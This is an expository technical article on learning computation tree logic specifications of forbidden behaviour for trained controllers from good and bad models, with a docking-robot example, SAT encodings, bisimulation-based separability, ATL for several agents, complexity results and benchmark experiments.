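# Learning branching-time specifications of forbidden behaviour for learned controllers

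## What is a branching-time specification, and what can it say about a controller?

A controller is a program that repeatedly observes a system and chooses an action, such as steering a warehouse robot or changing a traffic light. Engineers now train many controllers instead of writing them by hand, usually by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), and call the trained program a policy. A specification states exactly what the program must and must not do. Specifications that a machine will check are usually written as formulas in temporal logic, which adds operators for "always", "eventually" and "until" to "and", "or" and "not".

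Temporal logics can be linear-time or branching-time. In linear time each moment has only one possible future, while in branching time a moment may split into several (Emerson and Halpern, *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited*, 1986). A linear-time formula therefore describes a run, which is one sequence of states that the controller and its environment pass through. A branching-time formula can also describe futures that were possible but not taken. For example, in the requirement "the robot can never collide, and it can always still reach its dock", the first half is about what happens on every run, and the second is about what stays possible, whether or not the robot ever docks. Computation tree logic (CTL), which E. M. Clarke and E. A. Emerson introduced in 1981, is the standard logic for expressing both halves.

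Neider and Roy (2025) observe in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* that virtually all verification methods take a formal specification as given. Yet writing one by hand is tedious and error-prone, and the shortage of usable specifications is a recognised bottleneck. An alternative is to learn the formula from examples, but Roy and Neider (2023) note in *Inferring Properties in Computation Tree Logic* that most work on this had addressed linear-time logics, and very little had addressed branching-time logics such as CTL. The examples are models of behaviour that the formula should accept and, where available, models that it should reject. Bad examples can be dangerous to collect, and learning from good ones alone raises its own difficulties.

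A formula is also easier to read than most things a learning algorithm could return. An earlier method in control used tree automata, machines that accept or reject whole trees of behaviour, to describe the set of physical systems for which a controller's output is correct. Tree automata are exact, but hard to compute and even harder to understand. *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies* (2025) instead learns CTL formulas, which are less expressive but short and readable.

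### A docking robot as a model

CTL formulas are true or false of a Kripke structure, called a model from here on. A model has a finite set of states, a subset of initial states, a relation giving the possible steps from each state, and a labelling that lists the basic facts true in each state. Every state must have at least one next state, so runs never end. A robot that halts is modelled as repeating its last state forever.

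Let M be a model of a docking robot with two possible facts, c for "collision" and d for "docked". The robot starts at state s0, which has neither fact, and from there it can step to s0 again or to s1. State s1 has d, and its only step leads back to s0. No state of M has c.

An engineer might draw the model M by hand, or a program can build a model from a trained policy. The program runs the policy in every reachable state and adds only the states to which the chosen action can lead. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) says the tool COOL-MC works this way.

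Unrolling M from s0 gives an infinite tree. The root has two children, one for waiting and one for docking. The waiting child again has two children, the docked child has one, and so on. The logic is named after this computation tree, and each infinite path down the tree is a run.

### The operators

Every temporal operator of CTL is a pair of letters. The first quantifies over the runs that start at the current state, with A meaning all of them and E meaning at least one. The second concerns a single run: X means "at the next state", F means "now or at some later point", G means "now and at every later point", and U means "until". On a run, f U g holds if g holds at some point and f holds at every point before it. The eight resulting operators appear below, with the states of M at which each formula is true.

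| Formula | Condition at a state | Where it holds in M |
|---|---|---|
| EX d | some next state has d | s0 |
| AX d | every next state has d | nowhere |
| EF d | some run reaches d | s0, s1 |
| AF d | every run reaches d | s1 |
| EG ¬d | some run avoids d for ever | s0 |
| AG ¬c | no run ever meets c | s0, s1 |
| E[¬c U d] | some run reaches d with no collision on the way | s0, s1 |
| A[¬c U d] | every run reaches d with no collision on the way | s1 |

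Formulas can be nested. For example, AG EF d holds at a state if, from every point on every run starting there, some continuation reaches the dock. A formula holds on a model if it holds at all the model's initial states.

The eight operators are not independent. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla (1986), in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, start from X and U and define the rest. EF f is E[true U f], and AF f is A[true U f]. EG f is ¬AF ¬f, and AG f is ¬EF ¬f. The quantifier flips under the negation, as it does in ordinary logic, where "everyone is honest" denies "someone is dishonest". (The definition of G printed in Roy and Neider's paper leaves the quantifier unflipped, which must be a slip.)

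If EF c describes a harmful possibility, its negation, AG ¬c, prohibits it and is also a CTL formula. Exactly one of the two holds at any state. Rensink (2026) points out in *Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples* that linear-time logic lacks this property. A system satisfies a linear-time formula only when all its runs do, so if one run reaches p and another loops for ever without p, the system satisfies neither "F p" nor "not F p".

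The size of a formula is the number of its distinct subformulas. If all eight operators count as primitive, as in the grammar of *SAT-based Learning of Computation Tree Logic* (Pommellet, Stan and Scatton, 2024), then AG EF d has size three: the formula itself, EF d, and d. EF d ∧ AG EF d has size four, because EF d appears twice but counts once. Size also depends on which operators are primitive, so a limit on size means little until the operators are fixed. Without F and G, for example, AG EF d becomes ¬E[true U ¬E[true U d]], which has six subformulas if the constant "true" is counted.

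### Checking the robot by fixed point

Model checking is the task of deciding whether a formula holds on a model. The method works upwards from the smallest subformulas and computes, for each, the set of states where it holds. For facts, for "and" and "not", and for EX, one look at the labels or the next states is enough. EU and EG need repetition:

- For E[f U g], start with the states where g holds. Add any state where f holds and from which some step leads into the set. Stop when nothing more joins.
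- For EG f, start with the states where f holds. Remove any state from which no step leads back into the set. Stop when nothing more drops out.

Each final set is a fixed point, meaning that another round leaves it unchanged. Roy and Neider's rules describe the first as the smallest set closed under the adding step and the second as the largest set from which the removing step removes nothing. These rules cover every CTL formula, because the A operators can be written using E operators and negation.

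The formula AG ¬c means the same as ¬EF c. No state in M has c, so the set of states satisfying EF c starts empty. It stays empty because a state can be added only if it has a step to a state already in the set. AG ¬c therefore holds at both states.

For EF d, the set starts as {s1}. State s0 has a step to s1, so s0 is added, and the set is complete. AG EF d is equivalent to ¬EF ¬EF d. Since EF d holds in both states, ¬EF d holds in neither, so EF ¬EF d also holds in neither. Its negation, AG EF d, therefore holds in both states, so M satisfies AG EF d.

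AF d, by contrast, fails on M. It is equivalent to ¬EG ¬d, and the set for EG ¬d starts as {s0}, because s0 is the only state that lacks d. This state stays in the set because it has a step to itself. EG ¬d therefore holds at s0, and AF d holds only at s1, where the robot is already docked. M starts at s0, and the run that stays there forever violates AF d because the robot never docks, although it could at any step.

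The algorithm of Clarke and colleagues checks a formula against a model in time proportional to the formula's length multiplied by the total number of states and steps in the model. In 1986 it could handle machines with several hundred states in seconds. One of their examples was a protocol that keeps two processes from using a shared resource at once. The checker confirmed AG(T1 → AF C1), which means that whenever process 1 starts trying to get the resource, it eventually succeeds on every possible run.

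### What branching adds

A collision on a single run of the robot refutes AG ¬c, but no single run can confirm it if the system has other runs. One docking confirms EF d, but a run without a docking does not refute it, however long the run is. A single run can neither confirm nor refute AG EF d. A run on which the robot never docks does not refute it, because the dock may have been one step away the whole time. Even a run on which the robot docks every other step does not confirm it, because a turn the robot did not take might have led somewhere from which it could not return to the dock.

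Evidence about such a formula has to include part of the branching structure, which is why Rensink calls CTL counterexamples conceptually harder than linear-time ones. He illustrates this with a small board game and the formula EG(¬win ∧ EF win), which holds when there is a run on which winning always remains possible but never happens. The player can produce such a run by going round a loop. The robot can do the same, since EG(¬d ∧ EF d) holds at s0.

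No linear-time formula can replace these. Emerson and Halpern prove this for EF using two states. P is false in the first state, which has a step to itself and a step to the second. P is true in the second state, which only loops. EF P therefore holds at the first state. If we delete the second state, EF P fails at the first, but every run that remains was a run of the original. Any condition of the form "all runs satisfy q" that held before the deletion therefore still holds, so EF P is not equivalent to any condition of that form.

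The gap widens with nested operators. Let M′ be M with one more state, s2, where neither c nor d holds. The robot can step from s0 to s2, and from s2 it can step only to s2, as if its battery had gone flat. An observer who records only c and d gets the same set of records from M and M′, even when infinite runs are included. Every run of M is also a run of M′. A run of M′ that enters s2 shows neither fact from then on, and M produces the same record by taking the same steps up to that point and then waiting at s0 forever. Yet AG EF d holds on M and fails on M′, because the robot cannot reach the dock from s2.

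So even a complete collection of recorded runs would not settle whether AG EF d holds, though it would settle EF d, since one would only have to look for a run containing d. *Equivalence-Checking on Infinite-State Systems* gives a similar textbook example of two processes that have the same possible sequences but make their choice at different moments. Both perform a and then either b or c, but in one process the step a already determines which follows, while in the other both remain possible after a.

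Learning a branching-time formula from logs therefore requires first assembling the logs into a model, which means deciding which moments in different runs count as the same state. Merging all the moments with neither fact gives M, while keeping some of them apart may give M′. The logs do not determine which moments to merge, so a learned formula such as AG EF d depends on the assumptions made in merging. Recording more helps, because the records of M and M′ would differ if the log also showed the battery level.

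CTL can distinguish two models exactly when they are not bisimilar, where bisimilarity is a step-by-step matching of the models. Browne, Clarke and Grümberg (1988) define it in levels. Two states are equivalent at level 0 if they have the same facts. They are equivalent at level n + 1 if they have the same facts and, for every step from either one, the other has a step to a state that is equivalent at level n to the one reached. States equivalent at every level are bisimilar, and two models are bisimilar if their initial states are.

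M and M′ pass levels 0 and 1, since in both the robot starts in a state where no facts hold and can step to a state with d or to one without. They fail level 2 because in M′ the robot can step to s2, where d is false and no next state has d, and M has no matching step. M's only next state without d is s0 itself, and from there the robot can reach the dock in one step.

On finite models, bisimilar states satisfy the same CTL formulas, and states that are not bisimilar differ on at least one. Browne and colleagues proved this for CTL*, which contains both CTL and linear-time logic, and showed that whenever a CTL* formula distinguishes two finite models, some CTL formula does too. If we split s0 into two copies, each with a step to the other and a step to s1, the new model has three states but is bisimilar to M, so no CTL formula can distinguish the two models. This limit is reasonable, since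 it is hard to see why anyone would want to distinguish them.

### From open choices to one controller

M has two steps out of s0, and the model doesn't show what decides between them. It could be the controller, chance, or a person in the room opening a door. CTL treats these cases alike, so the meaning of AG EF d depends on which one applies. If the controller decides, the formula means that docking stays within the controller's power. If chance or a person decides, it means that circumstances never rule docking out.

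If the controller is fixed and deterministic, always choosing the same action in the same state, and its environment is also deterministic, then only one run remains. A and E then coincide, because "all runs" and "some run" refer to the same run. A controller that docks whenever it can turns M into a cycle between s0 and s1, on which AF d and AG EF d both hold. A controller that always waits turns M into the single state s0 with a loop, on which EF d and AG EF d are both false, although M satisfies both.

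AG ¬c still holds in either case, because removing steps cannot create a new run. If a ban on reaching some state holds for everything the robot could do, it also holds for every controller that picks among those options. A claim that something stays possible may fail once steps are removed, so it has to be checked again on the model that the controller produces.

With finitely many states, a single deterministic run must eventually repeat, so its model is a line of states ending in a loop. Pommellet and colleagues call such models lasso-shaped, and observe that learning CTL formulas from them is equivalent to learning linear-time formulas from single runs. Branching therefore adds nothing for a controller whose runs are deterministic, but it matters when the sensors are noisy, other agents move about, or the policy picks actions at random.

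Researchers have long disagreed about how useful possibility claims are. Lamport (1998), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, accepts that they may tell us nothing about a system. If a user can always press a key, we gain little by proving that the letter might then appear on the screen. He values these claims as a sanity check on the mathematical model, which should permit the events that the system cannot prevent. Emerson and Halpern thought linear time generally adequate for verifying existing programs, and wanted branching time for specifications that must guarantee alternatives. A recent application tends to support their view of linear time. *CaMeLoT* (2026) translates a language-model agent's plans into transition systems and checks CTL formulas on them before the agent may act, but acknowledges that a linear-time logic would have been enough for its examples.

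Lamport's doubt seems right for plain prohibitions, since AG ¬c ("c never happens") has a direct linear-time equivalent. It has less force where losing an option is itself the harm. For example, a robot that drives into a corner it cannot leave has not collided with anything, but AG EF d rules this out because it requires that the robot always be able to reach d.

CTL also has gaps. AF d fails on M only because of a run on which the robot passes up an open dock at every step. One might want to exclude such runs as unfair, but CTL cannot express "d eventually holds on every fair run". Clarke and colleagues worked around this by redefining A and E to range over fair runs only. If fairness in M requires the robot to dock infinitely often, AF d becomes true at s0. CTL cannot express how likely a step is either, so AG ¬c is false both for a robot that collides on every trip and for one that collides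 on one trip in a billion.

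## How is a formula computed from good and bad models?

Passive learning of CTL starts from a sample made up of a finite set P of positive models and a finite set N of negative ones. The task is to find a smallest formula that holds on every model in P and on none in N. Pommellet and colleagues explain that the learning is "passive" because the data are fixed in advance and the learner cannot query the system for more.

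Most of the difficulty comes from requiring the smallest formula. For linear-time formulas, Neider and Gavran (2018) observe in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* that the task is simple without this requirement. For each pair of a good and a bad example, one writes a formula describing the first point where they differ, then joins these formulas with "and" and "or". The result classifies the sample correctly, but it only lists differences and overfits the data. Requiring a smallest formula helps prevent overfitting and makes the result easier to read. However, formulas with different meanings can tie for the smallest size, and Neider and Gavran's method does not rank them.

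### Templates

Earlier methods kept the search small by fixing the shape of the formula in advance. In 2000, William Chan worked with CTL queries, which are formulas with one gap, such as AG ?. His method looks for the strongest combination of facts that can fill the gap. In the docking robot's model M, no facts hold in one state and only d holds in the other, so the strongest filling is ¬c and the query yields AG ¬c. The method needs no bad model. But the gap can take only facts joined by "and", "or" and "not", so the user has to supply all the temporal operators.

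Andrzej Wasylkowski and Andreas Zeller wanted to find the conditions under which Java methods may be called. They turned the code into Kripke structures and used model checking to test CTL formulas on them. According to Roy and Neider, Wasylkowski and Zeller found that this did not scale to formulas of arbitrary shape, so they too used templates instead. Pommellet and colleagues list four templates: AF a, EF a, AG(a → AX AF b) and AG(a → EX EF b), where a and b are single facts.

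Templates can miss the kind of difference that branching-time logic is meant to express. With the facts c and d, these four templates give twelve formulas, and each has the same truth value on M as on M′, the model in which the robot's battery can go flat. AG EF d separates the two models but fits none of the templates.

### Making the formula the unknown

Neider and Gavran removed the need for templates in linear-time logic by translating the learning problem into Boolean satisfiability (SAT). A SAT solver takes a formula with true/false variables and looks for values that make it true. SAT is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every input, but modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables.

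Roy and Neider extended the idea to CTL in 2023, and Pommellet and colleagues independently developed a similar translation. For a sample and a size n, the translation produces a propositional formula Ωn that is satisfiable exactly when some CTL formula of size n fits the sample. Any satisfying assignment encodes such a formula.

Ordinary model checking starts from a known formula, but here the formula is unknown, so Ωn uses conditional statements to describe the model checking of every candidate of size n at once. Each statement specifies the states in which a part of the formula holds if that part is a particular operator, such as EX or negation.

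Roy and Neider represent a formula as a graph with one node for each distinct subformula, so the number of nodes is the formula's size. They number the nodes from 1 to n, giving every node a higher number than its parts. Node n is the whole formula, and node 1 must be a fact. The operators are ¬, ∧, EX, EG and EU, which are enough to express all of CTL.

The graph for ¬E[¬c U c], for example, has four nodes. Node 1 is c, node 2 is ¬c, node 3 is E[¬c U c], and node 4 is the whole formula. Although c appears twice in the written formula, both occurrences share node 1. The formula is equivalent to AG ¬c but doesn't use A or G. If a run reaches a collision, it reaches a first one, and c is false in every state before that, so E[¬c U c] holds exactly where EF c does.

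Two groups of variables describe the unknown graph. The variable x(i, λ) is true if node i has the label λ, which may be a fact or an operator. The variables l(i, j) and r(i, j) are true if node j is the left or right child of node i. Constraints on these variables require that every node have exactly one label, that every node after the first have exactly one left and one right child with lower numbers, and that node 1 be a fact. An operator such as ¬ needs only one child, so the encoding ignores its right child. (Roy and Neider's printed constraint on labels ranges over operators alone, which would leave no room for facts. Neider and Gavran's original includes both.)

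A third group connects the graph to the models. For each model, the variable y(i, s) is true if subformula i holds in state s. The simpler labels need these constraints, which apply to every state s:

- If node i is the fact p, then y(i, s) is true exactly when s has p.
- If node i is ¬ with child j, then y(i, s) is true exactly when y(j, s) is false.
- If node i is ∧ with children j and j′, then y(i, s) is true exactly when y(j, s) and y(j′, s) are both true.
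- If node i is EX with child j, then y(i, s) is true exactly when y(j, s′) is true for at least one next state s′ of s.

### Unrolling the fixed points

EU and EG are harder because the condition that the final set has to meet can have more than one solution. For node 3 above, the condition is that E[¬c U c] holds in a state if c holds there, or if c is false there and E[¬c U c] holds in some next state. On M, where nothing ever collides, this condition has two solutions. The correct one makes the subformula false in both states. The other makes it true in both, because s0 could supposedly lead to a collision through s1, and s1 through s0. A solver given only this condition could pick the wrong solution.

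The remedy is to write out the rounds of the fixed-point computation one by one. Roy and Neider add a variable y(i, s, k), which is true if state s belongs to the set for node i in round k, for k from 1 to |S| + 1, where |S| is the number of states in the model. Suppose node i is EU with left child j and right child j′. Then:

- y(i, s, 1) is true exactly when y(j′, s) is.
- y(i, s, k + 1) is true exactly when y(i, s, k) is, or when y(j, s) is true and y(i, s′, k) is true for some next state s′.

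If node i is EG with child j, the set shrinks instead of growing:

- y(i, s, 1) is true exactly when y(j, s) is.
- y(i, s, k + 1) is true exactly when y(j, s) is true and y(i, s′, k) is true for some next state s′.

In both cases, y(i, s) takes its value from the last round. The circular justification is no longer possible, because membership in one round can depend only on the previous round.

A propositional formula cannot contain the instruction "repeat until nothing changes", so the number of rounds has to be fixed in advance. Roy and Neider prove which states each round contains, which shows why |S| + 1 rounds are enough. For E[f U g], round k contains the states that can reach g in fewer than k steps through states satisfying f. A shortest such path never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than |S| steps. For EG f, round k contains the states that begin a path of k states all satisfying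 f. A path of |S| + 1 states must visit some state twice, so a path can repeat that loop for ever. If the set stops changing earlier, the remaining rounds leave it the same.

The rounds account for most of the variables. For n = 5 and a model with 10 states, there are 5 × 10 × 11 = 550 round variables, compared with 50 of the plain y(i, s). Each further model of that size adds another 600 variables. All the models share the graph variables, which number only 55 with two facts and five operators. Doubling n would double the 550, whereas doubling the number of states would raise it to 2,100, so the number of round variables grows faster with model size than with formula length.

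Pommellet and colleagues use fewer rounds. They limit the rounds for each state to its recurrence diameter, the length of the longest path from it that visits no state twice. In M this is 1 for both states. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so they overestimate it by grouping together states that can all reach one another. They also build their basic encoding on the A operators instead of the E operators, and they offer a version in which each node can include a negation, so that AG ¬c has two nodes instead of three. They warn that the smallest formula by this count may not be the smallest by the usual one.

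### Fitting the sample

The last constraint applies to node n, which represents the whole formula. It requires y(n, s) to be true in every initial state s of each positive model and false in at least one initial state of each negative model.

This asymmetry matters when a negative model has several initial states. Suppose a robot crashes from one starting position and works correctly from another. A formula can then count as rejecting the model because it fails at the harmless position, even though it holds at the dangerous one. Pommellet and colleagues avoid this by labelling individual states as positive or negative and requiring the formula to fail at every negative state. With Roy and Neider's constraint, it is safer to give each negative model a single initial state from which the failure can occur.

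The learner then constructs Ωn for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and passes each to the solver. The first satisfiable one yields a smallest formula. If no formula fits the sample, the search needs another stopping condition, such as an upper limit on n. Neider and Gavran point out that the user can also add a constraint that rules out the formula just found and ask for another. Roy and Neider use this technique in the procedure that their counterexample-guided algorithm calls.

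### A case worked by hand

Let M be the only positive model, and let the only negative model, K, describe a robot that drifts while it waits. The robot starts at t0, and waiting takes it to t1, then t2, then t3. State t3 has c because the robot touches a wall there, and further waiting keeps it in t3. From each of these four states it can also step to t4, which has d, and from t4 it returns to t0. K and M are bisimilar if we erase the fact c, so any formula that separates them must mention c.

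For n = 1, the candidates are c and d, and both are false at s0, where M starts. The candidates for n = 2 and n = 3 also fail. ¬EX c holds on both models because the collision in K is three steps away. EG ¬c also holds on both because the drifting robot can dock each time before it reaches the wall. Only E[¬c U c] has different values on the two models, but it is true at t0 and false at s0, the reverse of what is required.

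With a fourth node the solver can negate it. The result is ¬E[¬c U c], and every other solution of size four is equivalent to it. The satisfying values amount to this table:

| Node | Label | Children | Holds in M at | Holds in K at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | none | nowhere | t3 |
| 2 | ¬ | 1 | s0, s1 | t0, t1, t2, t4 |
| 3 | EU | 2 and 1 | nowhere | all five states |
| 4 | ¬ | 3 | s0, s1 | nowhere |

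K has five states, so computing node 3 on K takes six rounds. After round 1, the set contains only t3, where c holds. Rounds 2 to 5 add t2, t1, t0 and t4 in that order, and round 6 changes nothing. In M, the set is empty in every round. Node 4 is therefore true at s0 and false at t0, as the sample requires.

Reading the result as AG ¬c relies on the quantifier flipping under the negation. With the slip in Roy and Neider's printed definition, AG ¬c would mean ¬AF c, which says that some run never collides. K satisfies this, so the formula would accept the model it was learned to reject.

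The collision in K is three steps from the start so that adding K to the sample eliminates two formulas weaker than AG ¬c. If the collision were one step away, ¬EX c would separate the models at size three, and the learner would return it before trying anything larger. That formula forbids a collision at the next step but permits one at any later time. If the collision were two steps away, ¬EX EX c would have size four, the same as the formula for AG ¬c, and the solver could return either. What a learned formula forbids therefore depends on how far into the bad models the failure occurs. If it occurs early in all of them, the learner can return a formula that permits the failure after the first step or two.

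Pommellet and colleagues tried the method on a real program, Peterson's protocol, which keeps two processes from using a shared resource at once and has a model with 55 states. They deleted one line of the program at a time and, for each deletion, learned a formula that held for the correct version and failed for the damaged one. Three of the six damaged versions led to AG ¬m, where m means that both processes are using the resource. The learner thus recovered the property the protocol is meant to guarantee without being given it in advance.

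Another deletion gave AG ¬AG AF t, where t means that it is process 0's turn. Pommellet and colleagues call this a fairness property. It is equivalent to AG EF EG ¬t, which means that from any point, the system can still reach a state after which process 0 may never get the turn again. The correct protocol satisfies this formula, but an engineer would probably not write it as a requirement. A smallest separating formula describes a difference between good and bad models, and someone still has to decide whether that difference is the reason the bad model is considered bad.

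### Several agents

M does not show who decides whether the robot docks. *Learning Branching-Time Properties in CTL and ATL via Constraint Solving* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) extends the encoding to alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which can express this. ATL replaces A and E with an operator ⟨⟨Z⟩⟩, where Z is a set of agents called a coalition. The formula ⟨⟨Z⟩⟩ F d means that the members of Z have a strategy that leads to d whatever the other agents do. In ATL models, every agent chooses an action at each state, and the choices together determine the next state.

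Suppose that at s0 the robot can go or wait, and a person can hold a door open or shut. The robot docks only if it goes and the door is open. Then ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ X d is false, since the person can shut the door, and ⟨⟨person⟩⟩ X d is false, since the robot can wait. But ⟨⟨robot, person⟩⟩ X d is true. The CTL formula EX d corresponds to this last formula, because E in effect lets everyone cooperate.

The encoding needs one new kind of variable and a new test for a single step. The variable a(i, g) is true if agent g belongs to the coalition at node i, so the solver finds the coalition along with the rest of the formula. In CTL, a state passes the one-step test for a set T if at least one of its next states is in T. In ATL, it passes if there is a joint action α such that every joint action α′ that agrees with α on the coalition leads into T. As a constraint, with δ(s, α′) for the state that α′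 leads to from s, this is

⋁α ⋀α′ [ (for every agent g, if a(i, g) then αg = α′g) → δ(s, α′) is in T ].

If the coalition is empty, every α′ agrees with α, so all next states must be in T, and the test is the same as for AX. If the coalition contains everyone, only α itself agrees with α, and the test is the same as for EX. The rounds for U and G are unchanged except that they use this test instead of the CTL one. This test takes more work because it compares each joint action with every joint action, including itself. The four joint actions at s0 therefore require sixteen comparisons, whereas the CTL test checks two next states.

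ATL also distinguishes between requiring that the person cannot force a collision and requiring that the robot can guarantee avoiding one. Suppose the robot and the person choose between two corridors at the same moment and collide if they choose the same one. Neither can determine the outcome alone, so ¬⟨⟨person⟩⟩ X c holds but ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ X ¬c fails. Bordais and colleagues note that such pairs of formulas are equivalent when at most one agent has a choice at each state, but not in general.

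ATL's extra expressiveness is less useful for a controller that is already trained. The formula ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ G ¬c means that some strategy keeps the robot from ever colliding, but the trained policy may follow a different one. If the policy is deterministic and the model includes only the actions it takes, the robot has no choices left, and ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ G ¬c means the same as AG ¬c. ATL is more useful before training, for finding out whether the robot has any safe strategy to learn in its surroundings.

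## When does a separating formula exist, and how large a problem can be solved?

If every model has a single initial state, a separating formula exists exactly when no good model in the sample is bisimilar to a bad one. This follows from Browne, Clarke and Grümberg's 1988 proof that every finite model has a characteristic formula, which is a CTL formula true of the models bisimilar to it and no others. Joining the characteristic formulas of the good models with "or" gives a formula that accepts every good model and rejects every bad one.

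### Characteristic formulas

The construction follows the levels in the definition of bisimilarity. For a state q, let C(q, 0) be the formula that lists which facts are true at q and which are false. C(q, n + 1) joins the following conditions with "and":

- C(q, 0) itself;
- EX C(q′, n) for every next state q′ of q;
- AX applied to the disjunction of those same formulas C(q′, n).

C(q, n) then holds at exactly the states that are equivalent to q at level n. In a finite model, the levels stop separating states at some level h. If the model starts at q, its characteristic formula is

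C(q, h) ∧ AG ⋀p [C(p, h) → C(p, h + 1)],

where p ranges over all the states of the model. The AG part makes every reachable state go on matching some state of the model.

The two states of M, the docking robot's model, already differ in their facts, so h is 0. After simplification the characteristic formula is

¬d ∧ AG[¬c ∧ (¬d → (EX d ∧ EX ¬d)) ∧ (d → AX ¬d)].

The formula requires the robot to start undocked, never collide, always be able to either dock or stay undocked when it is not at the dock, and always leave the dock after one step. It has 14 distinct subformulas if → counts as an operator, compared with three for AG ¬c. It is also a poor specification, because a robot that rests at the dock for two steps violates it.

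### Deciding whether a sample is separable

Nobody has to write out these formulas to find out whether a sample is separable. Bordais and colleagues describe a procedure that marks pairs of states, extending the method of Browne and colleagues to several agents. For CTL it works as follows:

1. Mark every pair of states, within or across models, whose facts differ.
2. Mark a further pair whenever one of its states has a step to a state that is already marked against every next state of the other.
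3. Repeat step 2 until nothing new is marked.

N states form N² ordered pairs, and every round except the last marks at least one new pair, so the procedure takes polynomial time. Pommellet and colleagues use a standard algorithm whose running time is nearly proportional to the number of steps in the models. The sample is separable exactly when every bad model has some initial state that is marked against every initial state of every good model.

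In this example, M is the good model and M′, in which the battery can go flat, is the bad one. The rounds follow the levels of bisimilarity. Step 1 marks pairs of docked and undocked states, the next round pairs the flat-battery state s2 with both copies of s0, and the round after that marks the pair of starting states.

If the procedure leaves a good and a bad starting state unmarked, no CTL formula separates them, and the engineer has to record more facts. This happens with the good model M and the drifting robot K if the log omits collisions. Running this test first makes sense because a search through formula sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on never ends if no separating formula exists.

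### How long the guaranteed formula gets

Pommellet and colleagues also show how to turn the marking into a separating formula. For M and M′, their construction gives AX ¬(¬d ∧ AX ¬d), which is equivalent to AX(d ∨ EX d). This requires the robot to be at the dock or one step from it after any first step. As constructed, the formula has six subformulas, twice as many as AG EF d. It also rejects a harmless robot whose dock is three steps away, because the construction describes where M and M′ happen to differ.

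For one good and one bad state, their bound on the formula's size is 5bʰ + 1. Here b is the largest number of next states any state has, assumed to be at least two, and h is now the level at which the two states can be told apart. With b = 3 and h = 10, the bound is 295,246.

The bound is pessimistic because it counts the parts as if none were shared. The construction produces only one formula for each ordered pair of states, and each formula adds at most b + 1 new subformulas. With 40 states and b = 3, the total is at most 40 × 39 × 4 = 6,240 distinct subformulas. The formula can therefore grow exponentially when written out in full, but its size, measured here in distinct subformulas, stays polynomial. Even so, nobody could review a specification with thousands of parts.

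### Why a short formula is hard to find

Bordais, Neider and Roy (2025), in *The Complexity of Learning LTL, CTL and ATL Formulas*, prove that deciding whether some separating formula has size at most a given limit B is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a guessed formula can be model-checked quickly. This argument requires the input to be at least as long as the formula, which is one reason Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, write B in unary, as a string of B marks.

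The hardness proof starts from the hitting set problem, in which one has to find at most k numbers that include at least one from each of several given sets. The paper's example has the sets {1, 2, 3}, {2, 4} and {1, 4}, with k = 2. The corresponding learning problem has eight facts, a1 to a4 and b1 to b4. The bad model is a single looping state where all four b facts hold. Each set has one good model, also with a single state, where aj replaces bj for every number j in the set. The limit B is 2k − 1 = 3.

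The numbers 1 and 4 are a solution to the hitting set problem, and a1 ∨ a4 is a separating formula of size three. Conversely, for each good model, any separating formula must mention a fact on which that model differs from the bad one, so the indices of the facts it mentions hit every set. It can mention at most two facts, because joining more would exceed the size limit. A fast method for finding short formulas would therefore also solve the hitting set problem quickly.

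The difficulty in this proof comes from choosing which facts to mention, since nothing changes over time in its models. A second proof, which needs only one fact, p, and no "and" or "or", shows that branching also makes the problem hard. The candidate formulas are chains such as EX AX AX EX p, and the learner has to choose between E and A at each place. Each good model is a path with branches to a state where p holds, at the places listed in one of the sets. A chain holds in that model only if it has an E at one of those places. A chain is false in a bad model exactly when it has at most k Es. The learner must therefore find at most k places that include at least one from every set. The corresponding problem for linear-time formulas, where E and A make no difference, is easy.

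The CTL problem also becomes easy if the learner leaves out X and U and allows only a fixed number of "and"s and "or"s. Nesting F and G soon stops producing new meanings, since EF EF f and AF EF f both mean the same as EF f. Only a limited number of formula shapes remain for each fact, and a program can check them all in polynomial time. This restricted language excludes requirements that use "until", but it includes AG ¬c and AG EF d, so NP-hardness is no obstacle to learning either of them.

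### A limit on the search, and another way to search

Bordais and colleagues proved in 2024 that if a sample has a separating formula, it has one of size at most 2ᴺ, where N is the total number of states. This bound holds for any choice of operators, including choices without X, for which the marking procedure does not work. *A framework for computing upper bounds in passive learning settings* (Bordais and Neider, 2025) extends the result to many other logics, including a probabilistic version of CTL.

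The argument uses the pigeonhole principle. Whether a CTL formula holds at a state depends only on where its subformulas hold. If two subformulas hold in exactly the same states of every model in the sample, one can replace the other without changing the result. A smallest formula therefore never contains two such subformulas, so if the sample has N states in total, the formula has at most 2ᴺ distinct subformulas, one for each possible set of states.

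M and K have seven states in total, so the limit is 2⁷ = 128, although the smallest formula found for them earlier had size four. For twenty models with 40 states each, the limit is 2⁸⁰⁰, which has 241 digits. The limit proves that the search ends, but it is too large to be a practical stopping rule.

By the same argument, a program can search through sets of states instead of formulas. It starts with, for each fact, the set of states where that fact holds. It then applies every operator to the sets it has and keeps any new set. On M there are only four possible sets, and c, d, ¬c and ¬d produce all of them, so every CTL formula agrees on M with one of those four. With several models, the program tracks combinations of sets, one per model, and stops when a combination accepts the good models and rejects the bad ones.

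Working with truth values avoids trying many formulas that mean the same thing on the sample. It takes exponential time in the worst case, whereas listing formulas one by one can take doubly exponential time. Bordais and Neider call enumeration the most efficient technique in practice, but the learners they cite handle linear-time and signal temporal logic. One of these learners already works with truth values, storing them as bits so that the next operator X becomes a bit shift. For CTL, Bordais and Neider give a size bound and a general algorithm but no timings.

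### Two sets of experiments

Bordais and colleagues tested their SAT-based learner on six CTL formulas taken from a textbook:

- AG AF p
- AG EF q
- AG(¬p ∨ ¬q)
- AG(p → AF q)
- AG(p ∨ AX ¬q)
- AG(AF p ∧ AF q)

They built random models by adding states one at a time, giving each state random facts, and adding random steps. They labelled a model good if the chosen formula held on it and bad otherwise. This produced 144 samples of 20 to 120 models, with 1 to 40 states per model. Each run was limited to 2,400 seconds and 10 gigabytes of memory.

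Running times were reasonable for small samples but rose with the number of models, most steeply for the longer formulas. Generating the constraints for "until" took the most time, and leaving that operator out while keeping F and G cut the running time by 46% on average. None of the six formulas needs "until", so leaving it out did not exclude any of them.

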